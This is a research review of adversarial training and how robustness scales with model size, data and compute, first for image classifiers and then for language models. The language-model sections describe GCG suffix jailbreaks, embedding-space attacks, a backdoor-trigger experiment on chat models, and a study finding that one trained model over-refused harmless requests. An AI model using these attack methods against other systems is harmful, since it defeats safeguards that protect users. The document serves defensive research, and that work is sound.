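| MNIST | 1/16 | 11.35% | 92.16% | 94.65% |
| MNIST | 1/8 | 11.35% | 93.93% | 94.65% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1/16 | 10.00% | 32.41% | 38.65% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1/8 | 33.29% | 35.55% | 38.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1/16 | 34.40% | 38.01% | 49.31% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1/4 | 44.99% | 47.19% | 49.31% |

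On MNIST, a pruned network with about 13,000 parameters can be 92% accurate under PGD, slightly better than a network with sixteen times as many parameters trained from scratch. It also classifies 97.3% of clean images correctly. The smallest architecture can therefore represent a robust function, and its collapse when trained from scratch was a failure of training. Pruning works only if training has already succeeded on the larger network. When Ye and colleagues pruned a scale 2 network whose training had collapsed, the pruned network collapsed too.

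They also tried to get the smallest MNIST network to train without pruning, using seven ways of setting the initial weights, three optimisation procedures and ten random seeds. Nearly every run collapsed to a constant answer. The few exceptions were much less accurate than the smallest pruned network, but they show that training can reach other solutions.

Inherited initial weights helped in one case. A network at scale 2 normally collapses, but it reached 90.2% accuracy under PGD when it inherited its starting weights from a network at scale 8. Weights from scales 4 and 16 didn't help, and networks at scale 1 failed every time. The abstract's claim that small networks cannot become both robust and accurate even with inherited weights is therefore too strong.

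The first layer of the large MNIST network helps explain why so few parameters can be enough. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust networks used only 3 of the 32 filters in this layer, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel value x, so it acts as a threshold.

For example, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, a black pixel with value 0 can rise only to 0.3, so the output stays at 0. A white pixel with value 1 can fall only to 0.7, so the output is at least 0.2. This is similar to the rounding that protects the classifier in Nakkiran's first construction.

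The other 29 filters in the first layer do nothing in the finished network, but they may have helped training find the three useful ones. Mądry and colleagues tried adding these features by hand to a network without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less clear. At one sixteenth of the full width, a pruned ResNet was 3.6 points more accurate under PGD than one trained from scratch. This closed only about a quarter of the gap to the full network, which was still 11.3 points ahead.

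The rest of the gap may reflect a limit on what the small network can represent, or a better method might close more of it. A pruned network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what its architecture can reach. Ye and colleagues found that removing whole filters, as in the table, preserved accuracy less well than removing individual weights.

In a third architecture, VGG-16, adversarial training left fewer weights near zero than ordinary training did, which is another sign that robust CIFAR-10 networks use more of their capacity. On MNIST, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network's weights tended to be sparser.

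The exact accuracies are somewhat uncertain. Ye and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its loss on the test images, which tends to inflate the results, and their main comparison uses PGD instead of a stronger combination of attacks. These choices apply to both pruned and unpruned networks and cannot explain an 80-point difference on MNIST, but they matter more for differences of two or three points on CIFAR-10.

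The best way to get a small robust network is usually to train a larger one and compress it with a method that takes robustness into account. According to the review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), such methods can maintain both accuracy and robustness, whereas naive compression may make a network less robust.

### Size without adversarial training

The experiments so far combine larger networks with adversarial training. Size alone does very little against a strong attack. In Ye and colleagues' MNIST experiments, networks trained without adversarial examples had 0% accuracy under PGD at every size. Their CIFAR-10 ResNets trained the same way also stayed at 0% under PGD as width increased sixteenfold, while clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 94.8%.

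Mądry and colleagues reported that "capacity alone helps", but they meant mainly against one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, widening a network trained in the ordinary way raised its accuracy under FGSM by about five points, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed below 4%.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, conclude that larger networks bring no "real robustness", which appears to contradict the capacity principle. They increased the number of filters in a convolutional network and trained it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Larger networks resisted FGSM and PGD more often, but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack.

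However, none of the networks in their study were trained on adversarial examples, so the result is not evidence against the claim that adversarial training needs capacity. The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, resisted PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss at least as well as they resisted ordinary PGD.

The attacks' results may also differ partly because the attacks limit perturbations differently. The Carlini–Wagner attack that Sun and colleagues used measures perturbations by Euclidean length and does not confine them to a fixed box.

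Sun and colleagues found a plausible reason why larger networks appeared more robust to FGSM and PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image became smaller as the networks grew, which can weaken these attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a different loss, so it can still succeed when the cross-entropy gradient is small. In that case, higher accuracy under FGSM or PGD is a sign of gradient masking.

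A study from September 2025 found that attack success fell with the logarithm of the parameter count across ordinary models. The study used random changes, masking and natural variations, and did not search for the worst-case perturbation. Such tests measure how often a model fails on typical disturbances, so they cannot show that larger models resist an attacker, who needs only one successful perturbation and can use gradients to find it.

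## How should a training budget be split between model, data and attack?

The computation needed for adversarial training is roughly proportional to the size of the network, times the number of images processed during training, times the work of attacking each image. Doubling any one of these doubles the total, so with a fixed budget, a larger network leaves less computation for data and the attack.

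### Why robustness needs more data

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified almost all of its training images under attack, but only half of the test images. More training examples can narrow that gap. An artificial task shows why robustness needs more examples than clean accuracy does.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values. Every value averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation 5. Which values rise with the label and which fall must be learned from data. A very simple method multiplies a single example by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but over 10,000 values the signal adds up while the noise largely cancels, so the classifier is right on more than 99.9% of clean inputs.

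An attacker who moves each value by 0.5 shifts the classifier's score by half the sum of the weights' sizes. The weights have an average size of about 4.1, so the score shifts by about 20,000. That is twice the typical clean score of 10,000, so nearly every answer changes. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the weights are less noisy and their average size falls to about 1.5. The attacker can then shift the score by only about 7,500, and the classifier is right on about 99% of attacked inputs.

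In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid needing extra examples for robustness on tasks of this form. When the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of input values, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with √d.

A shortage of data also affects how long training remains useful. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. This is the robust overfitting seen in Cevher's comparison. Stopping at the peak improved plain PGD training about as much as nearly any refinement other researchers had proposed by then.

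One way to get more data is to generate it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, lists several CIFAR-10 networks of the same architectures trained with different numbers of generated images. These are their robust accuracies at ε = 8/255:

| Generated images | 18 layers | 28 layers, 36 million parameters | 70 layers, 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
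| None | – | – | 57.1% |
| 1 million | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 or 50 million, from a better generator | – | 67.3% | 70.7% |

The 18-layer network trained with 100 million generated images is more robust than the 70-layer network trained without them. Going from 36 to 267 million parameters adds about three points in each row, while generated images add as much as 13.5 points for the largest network. The training recipes also improved between these entries, so not all of that gain comes from the data.

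*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison. It tests a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The researchers kept the architecture and training length fixed and varied the share of generated images in the training data. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Replacing 10% of them with generated images raised this to 62.6%, and replacing 90% raised it to 73.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. The researchers did not stop training early, so robust overfitting probably explains part of the poor result without generated images.

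### A formula for size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on model size and the amount of training data together. They trained eight WideResNets, the usual architecture for this task, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million generated images, and each network saw almost every image only once, which rules out overfitting by repetition. The attack was always ten-step PGD with the TRADES loss.

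They used seven image generators and measured their quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means that the statistics match. The generators' FIDs ranged from 35.5, which is poor, to 1.65.

The main fit, which leaves out the poorest images, predicts the loss on attacked test images as

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where

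B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

- N is the number of parameters. The first term is the loss that comes from a limited network size, and doubling N reduces it by about 15%.
- D is the number of training images. The second term is the loss that comes from limited data, and doubling D also reduces it by about 15%.
- E is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the given quality. Poorer images raise it, and they also lower B, so there is less to gain from adding more of them.

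A second fit predicts robust accuracy under 40-step PGD from the loss L, as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. For a network with 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of about 1.7, the three terms of the loss are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56. They add up to about 0.70, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained such a network, and it reached 73.7% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a percentage point lower than under this PGD test.

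Most of the predicted loss comes from the last term, which neither a larger model nor more data can reduce. Doubling both N and D would take four times the computation and add only about 1.5 points of accuracy.

Small networks trained on large datasets do worse than the formula predicts, so the group left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images. This shortfall agrees with the capacity principle, since a small network eventually stops benefiting from more data.

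### Spending a hundred times as much

For a fixed attack, training takes about 7,822·N·D floating-point operations (FLOPs), compared with the 6·N·D rule for ordinary language model training. The attack accounts for a factor of nine, and most of the rest comes from convolutional layers, which use each weight at many positions in the image.

The best model size N and the best amount of data D both grow as powers of the computation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the exponents in two ways. When they read them directly from the lowest loss that any network reached at each level of computation, they got 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data with the poorest images, and 0.56 and 0.43 with good images. When they derived them from the formula, they got 0.48 for size and 0.52 for data.

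Suppose the best split for some budget is 20 million parameters and 5 million images, and the budget then grows a hundredfold. With the first pair of powers, the network should grow by a factor of 100^0.73, or about 29, and the dataset by 100^0.27, or about 3.5.

| Estimate | Growth in size | Growth in data | New network | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor images | 29× | 3.5× | 580 million parameters | 17 million images |
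| Good images | 13× | 7.2× | 260 million parameters | 36 million images |
| Formula | 9.1× | 11× | 180 million parameters | 55 million images |

When the training images are poor, most of any extra compute should go into a larger network, because adding more images of the same quality helps little. When the images are good, model size and dataset size should grow at similar rates.

The two estimates for good images differ noticeably, but both imply that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its budget. When Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on a network with 79 million parameters and more images, robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. The split need not be exact, because halving the network from its best size and adding data to compensate takes only about 10% more computation.

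Results for vision transformers are similar. Wu, Song and colleagues started from a network with 71.3% robust accuracy. A version that took about three times as long per training step reached 72.2%, and training the original for three times as long gave 72.5%. Longer training was therefore slightly better for about the same computation. Training the slower version for five times the original length gave 75.0%.

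Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, are more pessimistic about the benefits of computation in general. They found that larger models did not bring proportionate gains in robustness, and that extra FLOPs helped adversarial training less than ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some leading methods exactly, which makes small differences between published results hard to interpret. Their study did not account for data quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues found changes both the best split of the budget and the achievable accuracy.

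### Where the attack fits in

The scaling formula has no term for attack strength because every network was trained against the same ten-step attack. Gowal and colleagues varied the number of attack steps for one network, and combining their results with the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of attack strength.

With K attack steps, TRADES uses as much computation per image as 2K + 7 forward passes. Using two steps instead of ten reduces this from 27 passes to 11, so the same budget allows about 2.5 times as much N·D. Near the budget of the 79-million-parameter network, the formula predicts that this increase in N·D would add about 1.3 points. But in Gowal and colleagues' experiments with extra images, going from ten steps to two led to a loss of 4.5 points.

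| Steps | Cost per image | Effect of the attack | Effect of the change in size and data | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | −4.5 | +1.3 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 15 | −2.9 | +0.8 | −2.1 |
| 8 | 23 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 39 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

By this estimate, cutting the attack below about eight steps is a mistake, and beyond ten steps the rest of the budget is at least as well used on model size and data. The differences between 8, 10 and 16 steps are too small to rank them. The estimate assumes that extra steps help every network and training method equally, which nobody has checked.

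A good one-step method can narrow the gap with multi-step attacks while using little compute. In Lin's tests on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was about one point below ten-step PGD's at the smaller perturbation limits (22.7% against 23.8% at the smallest). At the largest limit, N-FGSM collapsed to 0% while PGD kept 4.1%, so saving compute this way risks catastrophic overfitting.

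On ImageNet, researchers commonly use fewer attack steps. Singh, Croce and Hein trained with two-step APGD in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), and several of the strongest ImageNet classifiers were trained with three-step PGD. The usual perturbation limit on ImageNet is ε = 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10, and a short attack misses less when it has a smaller region to search.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does vary the attack across model sizes, though for text classifiers. In this experiment, larger models did not make up for a weak training attack, because no model trained against the weaker attack, which inserts random tokens, reduced a strong test attack's success rate to the 10% target.

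### The plateau near 90%

With unlimited model size and data, only the formula's last term, E, remains. For perfect generated images, E is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The ceiling is about 84% for the best generator in the study and 76% for one with an FID of 6.8, so reaching 90% would require better images than any the study used. An alternative version of the formula gives about 87% for perfect images.

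All these ceilings are extrapolations from networks that were less than 75% accurate under attack. Even if the formula holds, accuracy approaches the ceiling very slowly. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the computation used for the 73.7% network, the formula predicts about 80% accuracy with good existing images and 86% with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs.

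To find out why any error should remain, the research team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the people got about 64% of them right. Assuming the people would also have got right every image that the network did, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

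The researchers judged 727 of the images to be invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the picture look like another class, such as a horse that most people took for a dog. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%, and the estimate for people is 96.5%.

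This complicates the earlier evidence that the classes are far apart, because the box around an image can still contain a new picture that looks like a different class. Training attacks can create such pictures too. After ten steps of PGD, one training-style example labeled "horse" looked like a mixture of a horse and a dog. A stronger attack may find more such images, and training on them teaches the network labels that no longer fit.

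The agreement between the formula and the human study could still be a coincidence. The study had only three participants, all from the research team. The attack targeted the network, so the results do not measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. The share of invalid images may also change as networks improve, since earlier work found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily.

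The study also does not imply that robust networks classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, partly because only one of two disagreeing classifiers can match a person's choice. In a fairer test, 17 other robust classifiers matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

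### The best scores in 2026

In April 2026, the highest reliable CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was still 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scored 44.04%. A method called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, appeared to raise the 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced it to 73.10%, below the original score. Another network appeared to improve from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94% under an adapted attack. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% for their largest vision transformer, but it was not on the leaderboard.

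The leaderboard has changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reports that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. The top ImageNet entry had a robust accuracy of 62.12% at ε = 4/255. It also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower that score as well.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024) reports better ImageNet results from a much larger training run. A network with one billion parameters, trained on one billion images, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. To limit compute, training began with a long, lightweight phase and finished with a shorter, more intensive one. Robustness to perturbations that the training attack did not use also improved on the previous best by about 13 or 14 points. The result is consistent with the recommendation for CIFAR-10, but because model size and data grew together, it doesn't show how much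 each contributed.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) started much of the debate about clean accuracy. It describes a constructed task in which one input value matches the label 95% of the time. Many other values each correlate only weakly with the label, but together they predict it almost perfectly. A small perturbation can reverse all of these weak correlations without changing the first value.

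Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. Clean inputs with a wrong strong value make up 5% of the data, so the classifier misclassifies at most a fifth of them. An attacked input with a correct strong value looks exactly like one of these clean inputs from the opposite class, so the classifier gets at least four fifths of such attacked inputs wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

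Unlike the conflict in Nakkiran's first example, this one affects every classifier, however complex. But it exists only because no robust feature identifies the label perfectly. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that image datasets do not make such a conflict unavoidable, although the separation between training images is incomplete evidence because of invalid images.

In practice the cost is still substantial. Bunzel compared robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones:

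| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Robust networks | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Average clean accuracy | 87.5% | 66.6% | 73.1% |
| Gap to the same architecture, in points | 7.9 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| Gap to the best ordinary network | 12.0 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| The same gap for the ten most robust | 5.9 | 21.2 | 13.1 |

The best way to measure how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy is to compare each robust network with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs and more training data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, this comparison is possible for fewer than half of the robust networks, because many of the architectures have no ordinary results.

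The comparison can also understate how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training. The largest vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 95.8%, almost the same as the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for an ordinary WideResNet with 28 layers. But the transformer trained on 50 million generated images, while the WideResNet trained on only the 50,000 original images.

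## Do the two principles hold for language models?

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Adversarial training can follow the same loop as for images, but attacks on text are harder to define and require far more computation.

### Searching through text

The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a gradient step usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Suppose each embedding were a single number and the only two tokens had the values 0.2 and 0.9. A step from 0.2 to 0.3 lands on neither token, and rounding to the nearest one leads back to 0.2. To change the token, the attack would have to jump to 0.9, and the gradient at 0.2 may not predict the loss there well.

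Attacks on text therefore search through combinations of tokens. Many add a short suffix to the prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a strong attack of this kind, uses gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tries some of them on the model and keeps the best.

This takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, examined R2D2, which they describe as the first adversarial training method to make a language model more resistant to a range of attacks. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to make one adversarial example with GCG, while ten steps of PGD need ten of each. Training on a single batch with R2D2 took 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

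Text also has no natural counterpart to ε. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a long irrelevant paragraph may leave it unchanged. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change individual tokens from attacks that rephrase the whole prompt, and nobody can list every rephrasing. Researchers therefore choose a set of changes they can search, such as all suffixes of a certain length, and a model that resists those may still fail on others.

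### Size without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how model size affects robustness in two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong once they are attacked.

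Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to decide which of two words is longer, size made no difference.

The trend was clearer in the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where larger models more often kept refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, although its details are not public.

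Two earlier findings that Canale cites in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* fit this explanation. One is that larger models were harder to manipulate only if they had been trained on human feedback. The other is that resistance showed no relation to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. These results agree with those for image classifiers, where size alone gave almost no protection against a strong attack.

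### Larger models need fewer examples but more computation

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. They strengthened the attack during training, from 8 search steps to 64. At 64 steps with 128 candidates each, attacking the 200 examples takes about 1.6 million model evaluations.

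Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, at least partly because they often started out more robust. Large and small models then improved at similar rates, so the gap between them stayed about the same. But each round takes more compute on a larger model, so larger models needed more compute in total despite needing fewer rounds.

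Canale used the published data from these experiments to estimate how quickly the computation needed for adversarial training grows with model size, and registered the method before looking at the outcomes. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It counts all the computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until GCG with 128 steps succeeds at most 10% of the time. The success rate also had to stay below that level at the next checkpoint, and clean accuracy had to remain within two points of its starting value.

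On spam, the main task, all 16 runs met the target. If N is the number of parameters, the cost grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The last column shows what the estimates imply for a model ten times as large:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 4.0× |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 | 2.2× |
| Checking whether two passwords match | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2.5× |
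| Comparing the lengths of two words | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 | 3.1× |

All the Pythia models saw the same 300 billion tokens in pretraining, the general training on text that comes before any specific task. A model ten times as large therefore takes about ten times as much computation to pretrain. Adversarial training also takes more computation for larger models, but the amount shrinks relative to pretraining. On spam, it fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

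The exponent may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. To keep the total computation similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5, so the attack became stronger more slowly for small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the figures for small models and made the growth look slower than it was. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but they give an exponent anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87, a range too wide to show whether the change in recipe lowered the estimate.

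The result also comes from one author's analysis of small classifiers, with GCG as both the training and the test attack. Canale makes no claim about the largest current models. Extending the fitted curve to much larger models would be risky because the local exponent appeared to rise with size, although that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) also found that scaling in models that match search queries to documents was more regular after adversarial training. The effect of scale on resistance to attacks was noisy before the training and followed a precise curve afterwards. More training data improved robustness more than a larger model did, as in some of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, but the detailed evidence for this is about robustness to unfamiliar data rather than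 to attacks.

### Training against a weak attack

Howe and colleagues also trained the Pythia classifiers against a weaker attack, which tries suffixes of random tokens until one works or the budget runs out. They then tested the models with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models benefited less.

No model trained this way reached Canale's 10% target. The lowest success rates for GCG were still between 15% and 35%.

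GCG-trained models do better partly because they are also tested with GCG. A fairer comparison uses an attack that neither group of models has trained against. GCG-trained models resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time, and the improvement was similar across model sizes. They also resisted GCG with twice as many steps as in training, so the benefit is not limited to the exact settings they trained on.

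Robustness depended much more on where the attacker could add text. After training against suffixes, larger models kept most of their robustness when the added tokens came 90% of the way through the prompt, while some smaller models improved little. No model reliably resisted tokens added at the beginning.

In Canale's separate experiment on backdoors, the result also depended on what the training covered. Canale taught Qwen2.5 chat models with up to 14 billion parameters to give a fixed hostile answer whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. Safety training removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples when half of the prompts contained the trigger. When the safety training never included the trigger, the behaviour survived at four of five model sizes. The experiment illustrates what can happen when an attack fails to find a damaging input, although it was not adversarial training,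 since no attack searched for the trigger.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more from computation?

The classifiers never reached a point where attacks suddenly stopped working. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, both before and after adversarial training. If p is the success rate and C the computation spent on the attack, the relationship is roughly

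p / (1 − p) = c · Cᵃ

where c and a are constants for a given model and task. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time would reach 18% with four times the computation and 31% with sixteen times.

Adversarial training makes attacks that use the same amount of computation less likely to succeed. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. It succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining. Pretraining covered 300 billion tokens, so the attack used as much computation as pretraining on about 300,000 tokens, and adversarial training used as much as pretraining on about 3 million.

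Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the computation for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. The defender fared even worse when the attacker used a method or a position in the prompt that training had not covered.

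Larger models improved the defender's position. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes in the study. The study also compares how fast the compute for attack and defense grows, not the total each requires. A defender trains the model once, while the estimated attack compute is for each input, though an attacker may need only one success.

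### Searching among embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the compute-intensive search through text by applying PGD to the embeddings. Their attack adds a small perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the prompt and uses gradient steps to make a harmful answer more likely. The perturbed embeddings usually do not correspond to any text. The limit on each perturbation is between 5% and 10% of the average size of a token embedding.

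Training then makes a safe answer y more likely and the harmful answer ŷ less likely. For one harmful request x, the loss is

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

where δ contains all the perturbations. On its own, this loss can teach the model to refuse everything, much as small MNIST networks learned to answer "1" for every image. One version of the method, CAT, therefore also trains on ordinary conversations. The other, CAPO, uses a different loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

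By the paper's count, the whole CAT training process took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. CAT made models with 2 to 7 billion parameters more resistant to text attacks. For one 7-billion-parameter model, an attack that rewrites prompts succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% for a model trained with R2D2. Fine-tuning one of the models without any attack did not improve its resistance, so the perturbations were needed.

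One small model trained with CAPO resisted all the attacks in the main comparison. However, that comparison used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 7%. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only about four models.

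The usual argument for a strong inner search does not explain this success. In the example with tokens at 0.2 and 0.9, limiting perturbations of the first token to 0.1 allows values from 0.1 to 0.3, which excludes the second token. Even an exact search within that range would not find the worst text attack or bound its loss, so robustness must transfer from the perturbed embeddings to real text.

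*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified kind of language model, for which it proves a bound on the harm from text attacks that shrinks as the perturbation limit in training increases. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger perturbations made the model more robust but less useful, so in practice the limit cannot keep growing. The 2026 paper adds a penalty intended to improve this tradeoff and tests it on six models against six attacks.

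The embedding attack may not need many steps either. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced ten gradient steps with one full-sized step and obtained similar robustness, though the model lost slightly more usefulness. One step may be enough because the perturbation limit is small, as with FGSM on images, but the paper does not test this explanation.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training, which applies perturbations deeper inside the network. Their attack changes the values in a hidden layer and is designed to cause any failure, whereas the attack of Xhonneux and colleagues aims at a particular harmful answer. In some cases, the method helped remove models' responses to triggers that someone had planted in the training data. By July 2026, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* described perturbing embeddings and intermediate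 layers as established ways to avoid the computation needed to search through text.

Text attacks still have a role in training. MixAT combines them with embedding perturbations, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this works better than embedding perturbations alone, with a similar running time. That paper also describes a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that training against suffixes of a given length can protect a model against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. If that holds widely, training would not have to search for the longest suffix an attacker might use, though it would not address attacks that do not use suffixes.

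A model can also learn the style of the training requests instead of recognising harm. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story", but answered some harmful requests when the user asked politely. Standard tests of usefulness did not reveal the problem because they did not present questions in the chat format users see. Xhonneux and colleagues' own models refused fewer harmless requests but were also sensitive to phrasing.

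### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made many text attacks less successful. The benefit was much smaller for manipulated images, where the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39%.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra reasoning helps only if the model is already robust enough to follow instructions while under attack. They tested this on models that answer questions about images. Three related models had received no adversarial training, some, or a great deal. The researchers used PGD to make each model repeat an insult written in the image, with and without an instruction to ignore any text there. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means that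 the model resisted better:

| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. These figures are averages of just two runs, and the three models differ in how they learned to process images as well as in robustness, so a comparison within a single model is more convincing. McDonald and colleagues applied adversarial training to the image-processing part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning then improved the model's accuracy under attack considerably more than it had before the training. Reasoning therefore appears to add to adversarial training but does not replace it.

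### Which principle transfers?

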